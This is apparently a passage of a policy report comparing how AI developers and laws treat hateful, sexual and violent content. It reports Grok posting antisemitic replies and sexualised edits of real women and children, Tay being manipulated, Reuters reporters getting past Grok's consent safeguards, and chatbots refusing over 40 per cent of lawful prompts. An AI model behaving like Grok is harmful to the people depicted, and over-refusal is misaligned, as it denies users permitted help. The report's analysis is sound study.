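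Dialect causes a related error. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were by African Americans as when they were by others. Much of the error came from the human labels. When the researchers told annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A filter trained on the original labels would repeat the annotators' mistake in every product that uses it.

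Classifiers also flag counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate, because people who rebut a hateful claim often quote it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. Language models often failed to distinguish using hateful language from quoting it, so they mistook rebuttals for hate. Prompts that taught the models this distinction reduced the errors.

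Moderation filters differ in the mistakes they make. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Some systems flagged nearly any sentence with a slur in it, even a friendly one, while others gave more weight to context. The same sentence can therefore get a reply in one product and be blocked in another, even if both companies have the same written rules.

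Unlike a filter that sees a single post, a chatbot can read the whole conversation, but it still cannot check whether a user who claims to be gay is gay. The Model Spec avoids part of this difficulty by restricting what the model generates, not what users type. A gay user can describe a night out in reclaimed terms and get an ordinary, friendly reply without the model needing to repeat them.

People who build hate speech filters can paste in posts and have the model label them, but they may also want thousands of new examples, particularly of hate without slurs, which keyword lists miss. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to generate roughly 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups for *ToxiGen*, a dataset for training classifiers. Under the 2025 Spec, a model would probably refuse to write the toxic half. OpenAI says its content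 rules have no "good cause" exception and that the model should not supply new disallowed material even for seemingly legitimate research. Filter builders can use an open-weight model instead, though this is less convenient and the examples may be worse.

### How the developers word their rules

Anthropic's policy describes prohibited conduct more than prohibited language. Customers may not use Claude to incite, facilitate or promote "hateful behavior", or to engage in or promote discrimination based on protected attributes, including caste. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024) reproduces an earlier Anthropic policy that prohibited encouraging "hate speech". In the version online in late November 2026, the section on hateful behaviour mentions neither hate speech nor slurs.

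The flatmate advert fits Anthropic's wording better than OpenAI's, because excluding a race is plainly discrimination but need not be an insult. The taunts are also easier to classify, because Anthropic has a separate clause against using Claude to shame, humiliate, bully or harass individuals, whether the victim is gay or short. The conduct approach is vaguer about slurs. It is hard to say whether one slur in a private chat promotes hateful behaviour, and customers can't find the answer in the policy.

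OpenAI's usage policy has an even narrower clause, which forbids "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", alongside a ban on threats, intimidation and harassment. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists the latest changes, none of which concerns hate. A user who persuades ChatGPT to write a bigoted essay but never shares it has broken no obvious clause about hate, though the model has violated its specification by writing the essay. The usage policy is stricter than the specification on campaign speeches.

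xAI's rules for Grok now appear under the company name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in effect since 14 August 2026, has no clause on hate, slurs or protected groups, and neither did xAI's January 2025 policy. The company does forbid harmful or abusive activities in general, pro-terrorist activity, defamation and any attempt to generate content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction. In practice that last clause makes much of xAI's hate rule depend on where the user lives.

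Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), says the terms of the Chinese developer DeepSeek restrict users from prompting its chatbot for hate speech or pornography. That description dates from March 2025, before DeepSeek's latest update to its *Terms of Use* (2026) on 27 March 2026.

Chinese developers also work to state standards. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. A related draft on training data, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists discriminatory content second among the main risks, after content that violates "socialist core values". TC260-003, a Chinese technical document of February 2024, named ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation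 and health as grounds of discrimination. OpenAI and Anthropic name neither region nor occupation. The Chinese list omits sexual orientation, so only its catch-all entry for other kinds of discrimination would cover the gay classmate.

### Hate speech law in the United States, Germany and the United Nations covenant

American law has no general category of hate speech. The government may punish threats, and incitement to imminent lawless action that is likely to succeed, but it may not punish a statement merely because it is bigoted. The trademark office once refused to register the name of an Asian American rock band because it was a slur against Asians, though the band wanted to reclaim the word. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the ban on disparaging trademarks violated the First Amendment. The office had treated a reclaimed slur as an insult, the same mistake the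 classifiers made. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so private companies are free to be stricter.

Germany criminalises much more. Under section 130 of its Criminal Code, inciting hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group in a way likely to disturb the public peace carries three months to five years in prison. The same section covers malicious insults that attack the human dignity of such a group, and public denial of the Holocaust. Since 2021, section 192a has also made it an offence to send degrading insults to a member of a protected group, including insults about disability or sexual orientation. German law exempts art, research, teaching and news reporting from its bans on Nazi symbols and Holocaust denial, so it separates quotation from endorsement much as OpenAI does.

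International human rights law falls between US and German law. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred "that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". The United States ratified the covenant with a reservation to that article. The UN committee that oversees the covenant wrote in 2011 that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with it, which casts some doubt on whether Germany's ban on Holocaust denial complies.

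In the Rabat Plan of Action of 2012, UN experts proposed six factors for deciding when hatred amounts to incitement: the social and political context, the speaker's standing, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. A chatbot can assess the content and may have some evidence of the intent, but it usually has no information about the user's standing or the eventual audience. A model that tried to apply all six factors would have to rely on guesses for most of them, which is a practical argument for a simpler rule like OpenAI's, even if that rule leads to more refusals.

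The audience also matters in German law. A reply that only the user can read is unlikely to disturb the public peace, so the crime would normally happen later, when the user posts the text. This doesn't apply to a chatbot that posts publicly itself, as Grok does on the social network X.

### Grok in July 2025

In May 2025, after Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an unauthorised change. It began publishing the chatbot's system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The published prompts showed that in early July xAI added a line instructing Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them well.

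On 8 July Grok's account on X began posting antisemitic messages in reply to users. It praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism. xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and stopped the account from replying in text. Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users and too eager to please.

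xAI published a fuller account on 12 July and apologised. It blamed an update to the software that feeds instructions to the Grok account, which had been live for about 16 hours and had brought back some old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way like a human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist views in users' threads and put engagement ahead of its values. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

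This explanation is plausible, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread will produce hate in a hateful thread. xAI stressed that the fault was separate from the underlying language model, but a few lines of instructions could only have this effect if the model had no firm rule against praising Hitler. A model with well-trained limits would have become ruder under xAI's instructions but still refused to produce antisemitic content.

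Microsoft had a similar problem with its chatbot Tay nine years earlier. Users found they could make it repeat whatever they typed and could influence its other replies. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it had overlooked. Tay was a far simpler program than Grok, but both companies let strangers' posts shape what their chatbots published without an effective check first.

xAI's repair did not end the problem. X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, for around 20 minutes according to The Daily Beast's *X Suspends Its Own Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again*. Grok attributed the suspension to inappropriate posts, though a chatbot's account of its own suspension is poor evidence of the cause. The article also quotes X's rules, under which users may not attack people on the basis of race, ethnicity or religion. Grok's public posts therefore come under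 a hate rule that xAI's own usage policy lacks. In March 2026 X was again investigating racist and hateful posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

### How often models produce hate in tests

Incidents like these reveal little about how often chatbots produce hateful content. OpenAI published some rates in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025. On a set of difficult conversations modelled on real use, the reasoning version of GPT-5 avoided disallowed output in about 88 per cent of cases involving non-violent hate and about 82 per cent of those involving threatening hate. OpenAI's models scored close to perfect on its older, easier set of hate prompts. The prompts account for most of the difference, so a failure rate for hate means little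 without a description of them.

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared six models in its *AI Index* of January 2026. Its researchers held more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025, using statements they classed as anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist or extremist. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it recognised and countered these statements. Claude scored 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

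The index rewards a model for rebutting a claim, so a model that summarises a bigoted argument neutrally loses points even if it insults no one. Grok's score of 21 therefore does not mean that it wrote hate in 79 per cent of its replies. People also disagree about when criticism of Zionism is antisemitic, and a model that declines to take sides there may score badly for reasons unrelated to slurs. The gap between Claude and Grok is so wide that these problems probably don't change which of them ranks higher, but they make the middle of the table hard to interpret.

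Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reached a similar verdict on Grok using a different method. The organisation, which reviews media for families, tested the app, the website and the public account on X, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". That rating also reflects weak age checks and other safety failures, so it applies to the product as a whole and does not measure hateful content specifically.

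Testing each model against its own developer's rules would be more direct. *SpecEval* (2025) describes the first systematic audit of this kind, which generated prompts from developers' published specifications and checked whether the models complied. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent between providers across a wide range of rules, most of which don't concern hate.

Few testers count refusals of lawful but offensive speech, though a model can lower its rate of hateful output simply by refusing more requests. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023) measured these refusals using "soft" hate speech, meaning controversial statements that may hurt members of a group but do not amount to incitement under international human rights law. The testers asked chatbots for the main arguments used to defend such statements. Most chatbots refused more than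 40 per cent of the prompts. They were also often willing to argue one side of a question but not the other, although the evidence for this was anecdotal. Developers have since replaced all of the models tested.

Outside testing also carries a legal risk. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires authorisation before anyone deliberately gets around Claude's safeguards to produce harmful output. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the user terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with academic research in mind, and found that they varied substantially. An automated monitor may not be able to tell a researcher who sends thousands of hateful prompts to measure refusals from a harasser who wants the output, so the researcher could lose the account before finishing the test.

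## Sexual content: minors, real people and adult fiction

Sexual content includes a pupil's question about reproduction, a novelist's bedroom scene, a fake nude of a classmate and a sexual story about a child, and developers have different reasons for allowing or refusing each. They ban sexual content involving minors without exception, even in fiction. They ban sexual content about real people who have not consented because it harms an identifiable person. Explicit fiction about adults does not cause that harm, so whether a chatbot should write it depends mostly on what kind of product the developer wants to sell, and developers have made different choices.

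### Minors, including fictional ones

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec bars the model from writing, elaborating on or justifying sexual content involving a minor, or suggesting other ways to find it. In one worked example, a user asks for a story about a first-year high school student having sex with a teacher. The model should refuse outright, though it may offer a story without sexual detail about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences.

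The model may still discuss child sexual abuse. It may cover the subject factually in sex education and include non-graphic references to it in a person's account of what happened to them. It can therefore help a survivor with a statement to the police or a student with an essay on *Lolita*.

The ban covers some fiction that ordinary publishers accept, such as a sex scene between two seventeen-year-olds in a coming-of-age novel. Anthropic's policy clearly prohibits that scene, because it defines a child as anyone under 18 regardless of jurisdiction and bans sexualising minors in fiction and in role-play with Claude. It also bans text designed to impersonate a minor, which an adult could use for grooming.

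Sexual content involving minors is also the only class that OpenAI excludes from its exception for text that users supply. OpenAI gives no separate reason for the exclusion. It justifies the exception by the small added harm and the needs of moderators, but neither reason applies well to abuse material. When the material records real abuse, each further copy injures the child again, as the US Supreme Court reasoned in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), and making the copy is usually a crime. US law requires American companies to report apparent abuse material that they find on their services, and their moderators don't need a chatbot to edit it before they report it.

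The case for the rule is weaker when a story is wholly invented, because translating it creates no new victim. The better defence there is practical, since a model cannot tell whether a pasted story is invented or describes a real child under another name, and a model that tidied up such a story would be helping to write it. Read literally, the rule still lets a model label a text as abusive, because a label is not sexual content.

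Companies enforce this ban more heavily than their other content rules. OpenAI (2025) says it filters abuse material out of its training data, blocks attempts to generate it and reports users who try to upload it. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* says that on 16 November 2026 the company released a tool for detecting such material, along with measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. People who ask ChatGPT for abuse material may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and repeat offenders may lose their accounts permanently, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*. Anthropic says it will report abuse material it detects, including material made with AI, to the authorities.

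The law is less uniform than the companies' rules. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography, partly because nobody abuses a child to make it. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower ban on computer-made images indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. It also separately banned obscene images of child abuse, including drawings, whether or not the child exists. Federal law also covers pictures altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual scene.

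Using AI to edit a real pupil's photograph so that it shows her in a sex act is therefore plainly illegal in the United States, while an image of an invented child is harder to prosecute. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that a man had a constitutional right to possess obscene AI images of invented children at home, but let the charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. The government appealed. A written story is illegal only if a court finds it obscene, which is difficult to prove, so developers' rules on text go well beyond American law. British law is stricter about pictures. It has covered realistic fakes, which it calls pseudo-photographs, since 1994, and a 2009 statute extended it to drawings and cartoons.

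### Real people who have not consented

A model asked to undress the woman in a photograph cannot check whether she agreed. It can refuse without checking, because almost nobody who makes that request could show her consent, and a wrong guess would seriously harm her. The usual advice to assume the best about users works badly here.

Anthropic bans creating, distributing or threatening to share intimate images without consent. It also bans tools designed to produce them, so a programmer who asks Claude to help build a "nudify" app breaks the policy even if no one has made an image yet. OpenAI mentions its "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn only in a comment on its erotica rule. Its model would normally refuse such requests under the erotica rule anyway, but if OpenAI relaxed that rule for adults, it would need to state the hard line as a separate rule.

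The transformation exception does not cover someone who uploads a photograph of a clothed person and asks for a nude version, since the model would be adding the disallowed content. Someone who pastes in a former partner's intimate messages for translation is harder to stop. OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have the right to use the material they provide, and relies on monitoring and reports to catch those who don't.

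### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

xAI also had a written rule. Its January 2025 policy prohibited depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. But in late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any picture on the network with Grok. Users replied to women's photographs with requests to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly in the same thread. Children were among the victims. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes edits that undressed them, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes showed them suffering physical harm.

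xAI's published safety instructions may have contributed. Ars Technica reported in January 2026 that they told Grok to assume good intent and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily imply a minor. That is true of the words, but it is a reckless starting point for a system that makes sexual pictures.

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI model classified about 65 per cent of the sample as sexualised, which implies roughly 3 million such images in 11 days. Staff then manually checked the sexualised images that seemed to show children and counted 101, which scales up to about 23,000 across all 4.6 million.

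Vergnolle writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. The sample contained only 101 cases, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group also counted people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, so some of the images would not meet a legal definition of abuse material. Because it did not have the users' prompts or the original photographs, it could not say how many images showed real people who had not consented.

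The New York Times, which counted only sexualised images of women, put the total at 1.8 million over nine days, or 200,000 a day. It also found that Grok had posted only about 300,000 images of any kind in the previous nine days. People could already make fake nudes with specialist apps, so the jump suggests that many users who would not look for an app will make them when it takes one sentence on a site they already have open. Publicity explains part of the increase, since Musk had shared a bikini picture of himself made with Grok. Even so, no other episode offers such good evidence that refusing these requests would prevent harm.

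At the start of January X put the responsibility on users, warning in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Banning an account does little for a woman whose picture is already circulating. On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users without changing what they could make. About five days later it said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block such images in countries where they were illegal.

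These changes left gaps. After the announcement, Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues to Grok and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, and for 29 of 43 in a second round later in January. A test by a few journalists cannot give a general failure rate, but the usual excuse that the model had no information about consent does not apply here.

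Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within weeks and restored access after X promised safeguards. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. Ofcom opened an investigation in Britain, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. According to TechSpot, the controversy, including the bans, forced xAI to make changes.

The two large investigations have moved slowly. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its case in October, nine months after opening it. In the same week, it warned X that it had serious concerns about how the network removes illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the Commission's investigation as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing law. X is contesting a €120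 million fine from the Commission, but the fine concerns transparency rules, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*, and is unrelated to Grok's images.

### The Take It Down Act and laws on intimate images

The main American statute is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, and it covers AI-made images if a reasonable viewer could not tell them from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

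The Act has limits that matter for chatbots:

- It punishes publishing an image or threatening to publish it. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it private does not break it.
- The removal duty applies to services that mainly carry users' posts, so it covers X but probably not a chatbot that shows an image to one person.
- An "intimate" image must show nudity or sexual conduct. Many of Grok's pictures put women in bikinis, and those fall outside the definition.

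A developer could therefore comply with the Act even if its model made fake nudes on request. During the Grok episode, the US Senate passed another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, and sent it to the House. The bill would let victims sue the people who make such images.

Britain went further in February 2026, when it became a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. Intimate images include those showing people in their underwear. In September Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

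The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, Vergnolle reports. Unlike a duty to remove images, a ban on tools applies to the supplier before there is a victim to complain. It is harder to apply to a general image editor than to an app that advertises undressing people, because the editor also has legitimate uses, such as changing the colour of a coat.

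### The train story and the anatomical question

The October 2025 Spec restricts explicit detail in adult fiction but not the subject of sex. For the "steamy" train story, the model should tell the user that it cannot write anything explicit, but keep the sexual tension. When another user asks, in blunt and rather childlike words, what happens physically during intercourse, the model should explain the biology. OpenAI marks a refusal to answer that question as a violation. The model need not ask the user's age first, which makes sense because a teenager needs the answer at least as much as an adult does.

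The train example is hard to reconcile with the rule it illustrates. OpenAI allows erotica in artistic contexts, and a short story seems to be one, yet the explicit version is a violation. OpenAI may mean that the sex has to serve some larger work. If so, a novelist who pastes in three chapters and asks for the bedroom scene has a better claim than someone who asks for the scene alone, though this is not in the Spec. One user titled a thread on OpenAI's community forum *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, and the wording of the rule makes that complaint understandable.

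Anthropic's policy is stricter and clearer. It bans depicting or requesting sex acts, content about fetishes or fantasies, and "erotic chats". The clause has no exception for literature, so read literally, it would prohibit a restrained sex scene in a serious novel. Claude's users therefore depend on the model and the company to apply it sensibly.

xAI chose the opposite course. Prompts that it published in 2025 told Grok that it had no restrictions on adult sexual content unless other instructions imposed them, and in the summer of that year xAI launched a flirtatious animated companion and a "spicy" setting for generated video. Nothing about written erotica forces a company to undress real people, and a developer could allow one and refuse the other. But a model trained to be relaxed about sex has to recognise a real person or a child reliably, because it can no longer refuse everything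 explicit.

Meta's rules have depended more on who the user is. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal standards that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages a mistake and removed them. Meta's 2025 licence terms for its open-weight Llama models ban child abuse material and sexual solicitation but contain no general ban on adult erotica. Anyone who deploys the models must also check users' ages where the law requires it.

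### What happened to ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI had been moving towards allowing more. In February 2025 it relaxed the Spec's rules on sexual and violent content, which it presented as a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". Parameter reports that the plan covered only text and would have kept limits on explicit images, audio and video.

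OpenAI scheduled the feature for December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, a reason Android Authority repeated. In September 2026 the project still had no launch date and the existing limits on erotica still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The October 2026 rewrite of the Spec may have changed the wording of the erotica rule.

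Press accounts give further reasons. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained on data that included sexual content also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. It also says that some employees could not reconcile the work with OpenAI's mission, and that some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that investors' criticism and resistance inside the company were decisive. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they fit the timing, since OpenAI dropped its video app Sora in the same week and was turning towards business customers.

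### Autonomy, attachment and age checks

Supporters of an adult mode have some strong arguments. Bookshops sell a lot of erotica, and an adult who reads it alone harms nobody else. Sex also matters to serious fiction, so a writing assistant that avoids sex scenes is less useful. Refusal can also make users less safe, because those who want erotic chat can get it from smaller companies that attract less scrutiny.

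Opponents worry mainly that users will become attached to chatbots. OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed adult mode, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. At the time, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

The evidence on attachment is only suggestive. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use, and the trial did not test erotica. Given this evidence, OpenAI's wish for long-term research is reasonable, though it was also convenient for the company.

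The worry applies far more to erotic role-play than to prose. Unlike a short story, a chatbot playing a lover has no set ending, and it remembers the user and replies at any hour. A developer could therefore let its chatbot write explicit scenes for novelists but not play a lover. OpenAI already draws a similar line for users under 18. Its rules bar first-person romantic or sexual role-play with them, even in fictional or educational settings, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*.

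In role-play, the user is one of the characters, so erotic role-play with a fifteen-year-old user falls under the absolute ban on sexual content involving minors, whatever the character's age. A developer that allows erotic role-play for adults can therefore enforce the ban only if it knows which users are minors.

OpenAI's system predicted age from how people use ChatGPT. In testing, it took minors for adults in about 12 per cent of cases, The Decoder reports, while The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10 per cent for users in general. The first figure matters more here because, with 100 million underage users a week, it would have meant opening adult mode to 12 million of them. OpenAI could lower that number by treating every doubtful user as a child, but more adults would then have to prove their age. Checking identity documents or scanning faces would be more accurate but would create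 a record linking a named person to sexual conversations.

OpenAI now uses the same prediction system to decide who gets ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced on 18 August 2026. The product applies to every user under 18 whom OpenAI can detect and rules out romantic language, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT for Teens*. It also tightens the limits on explicit sexual content (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). In October Common Sense Media tested the product and found failures in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Better age checks would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the product may not protect teenagers even when OpenAI detects them correctly.

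The law would have given OpenAI little guidance. Ofcom (2026) fined an online pornography provider £700,000 in September for having no age checks, but the British duty on pornography providers exempts content that is only text, and adult mode would have produced only text. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, a share that ChatGPT would be unlikely to reach. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, does apply to conversation. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing the user sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. The law does not require operators to find out which users are minors.

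## Violent content: depiction, incitement and planning

The main limit on depicting violence in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec is the rule on erotica, which also covers extreme gore. A chatbot can write a war novelist a battle scene with as many deaths as the plot needs. Stricter rules apply to text that praises violence, urges people to commit it or helps them carry it out, because somebody may act on it.

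| What the user wants | Example | Rule in the October 2025 Model Spec | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| To depict violence | A battle scene for a war novel | No extreme gore, except in art, news, science and similar contexts (system level) | Writes the scene |
| To praise it | A poem honouring a terrorist group's bombers | No praise for extremist agendas that promote violence (root level) | Declines, and may offer a factual account |
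| To urge it | A post telling followers to burn down a police station | No encouraging illicit behaviour (root level) | Declines, and may suggest a lawful protest |
| To carry it out | A plan for an attack on a school | No instructions, and no improvements to the user's own plan (root level) | Declines, discourages the user and points to help |
| To threaten a named person | A message telling a former partner that she will die | No help with illicit behaviour (root level) | Declines, and may offer a message without the threat |

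### From a war novel to a threat

OpenAI applies its gore rule to sounds and pictures as well as prose. Anthropic's rule concerns the attitude of the text and bars content that promotes, trivialises or glorifies graphic violence. A novel that makes a massacre horrifying is allowed under both rules. A gleeful slasher story probably counts as art under OpenAI's rule, but it arguably trivialises gore, and Anthropic's clause has no exception for fiction.

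Fiction can depict violence, but it can't include instructions for violence that would work in reality. A thriller can show a villain building a bomb, for example, but detailed steps are restricted content even when the purpose is artistic. Novelists lose little from this restriction, since their readers don't need working instructions.

Praise is harder to define. OpenAI's rule concerns extremist agendas, so it doesn't clearly cover a poem honouring a man who murdered his wife and had no agenda. The model has to rely on the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour for that. OpenAI also doesn't define "extremist" in the rule. In 1961 members of the African National Congress, Nelson Mandela's party, formed an armed wing to sabotage the apartheid state, and some of the party's leaders stayed on American terrorism watch lists until 2008. A student who wants an essay defending that decision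 to take up arms ought to get one. But the essay would endorse political violence, and OpenAI's exception covers only critical, discouraging or factual discussion.

People who incite violence address those who might commit it, while people who make threats address the victim. The fear a threat causes is harmful even if no attack follows. The message to the former partner is easy to recognise as a threat. A message that mentions only what time she walks her dog may frighten her just as much, but a model with no information about the relationship could treat it as small talk.

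Some users express a wish to commit violence without asking for anything. If someone writes that they want to shoot a person, OpenAI wants the model to suggest talking to a trusted friend or a professional and to offer further help. It treats a bare refusal as a minor fault, and asking whether the user already has a gun as a violation.

### Three users who bring up ISIS

OpenAI illustrates its extremism rule with three requests about ISIS, also known as Islamic State. (This describes the October 2025 version. Mowshowitz found the October 2026 text similar overall, though the examples may differ.) The first user simply asks about the group, and the model should answer in full, covering its origins in al-Qaeda in Iraq, its ideology and its mass killings. OpenAI calls this answer "factual and discouraging". It needs no added warning because an accurate account of ISIS is discouraging enough.

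The second user wants the recruitment leaflet, which OpenAI forbids even with a condemnation of ISIS attached. Only the person who asked for the leaflet will see the condemnation, since they can delete it before young people read the leaflet. Similarly, a model still helps the bomb-builder in OpenAI's geometry example if it declines to help but gives the volume of the sphere.

Critical framing justifies quoting a line of old propaganda to a user who wants the harm explained, because any history of the period might print those few words. That reasoning doesn't extend to the leaflet, which is new, complete and ready to hand out.

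The third user says he has been considering joining ISIS because it claims to defend traditions. He hasn't asked for anything, so there is nothing to refuse. Refusing to talk would cut him off just when he has told somebody, while his recruiters would presumably keep talking to him. OpenAI therefore wants the model to calm the situation, discourage him and, if relevant, describe the ideology as harmful and widely discredited, without lecturing. Its example of a violation is a neutral account of how people join, from radicalisation to travel. That account comes close to giving this man directions, though a criminology student could reasonably ask for it.

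OpenAI's sample reply to him is not very persuasive. It lists the governments and international bodies that class ISIS as a terrorist organisation, mentions the group's abuses and the legal risk, and suggests speaking to someone he trusts or to a crisis service. A man who already distrusts Western governments may count their disapproval in ISIS's favour, and nobody has asked him which traditions he means. It might work better to tell him that ISIS blew up mosques and shrines and killed many Muslims who disagreed with it.

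Tests of chatbots with users like him are rare. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand, has built a benchmark called Elevate to study what happens when someone brings a chatbot a grievance. The foundation has used it to test 11 chatbots for radicalisation risk, reports Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*

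### *Brandenburg v. Ohio* and the stricter rules of companies

The American government could not ban much of what chatbots refuse under these rules. In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a rally in Ohio that there might have to be some revenge if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it.

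The Court reads imminence strictly. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), it overturned the conviction of an anti-war demonstrator. While police were clearing a street, he had shouted that the crowd would take it later. The justices reasoned that, at worst, he was calling for illegal action at some indefinite time.

By that standard, the ISIS leaflet is probably protected if someone writes it independently, because it is meant to recruit members rather than provoke an immediate attack. Writing it under the direction of ISIS would be a crime. Federal law bans material support for designated foreign terrorist organisations, and in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Court upheld that ban even for some forms of speech. The poem for the bombers is also protected, as is an essay arguing that a government deserves to be overthrown by force. OpenAI's model should refuse to write the leaflet and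 the poem, and might refuse the essay.

American law gives far less protection to speech that helps someone carry out an attack. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The court held that *Brandenburg* does not protect someone who intentionally assists a crime, and the publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it meant to assist criminals. Company rules on planning violence are therefore fairly close to American law, while their rules on praising or urging violence are much stricter.

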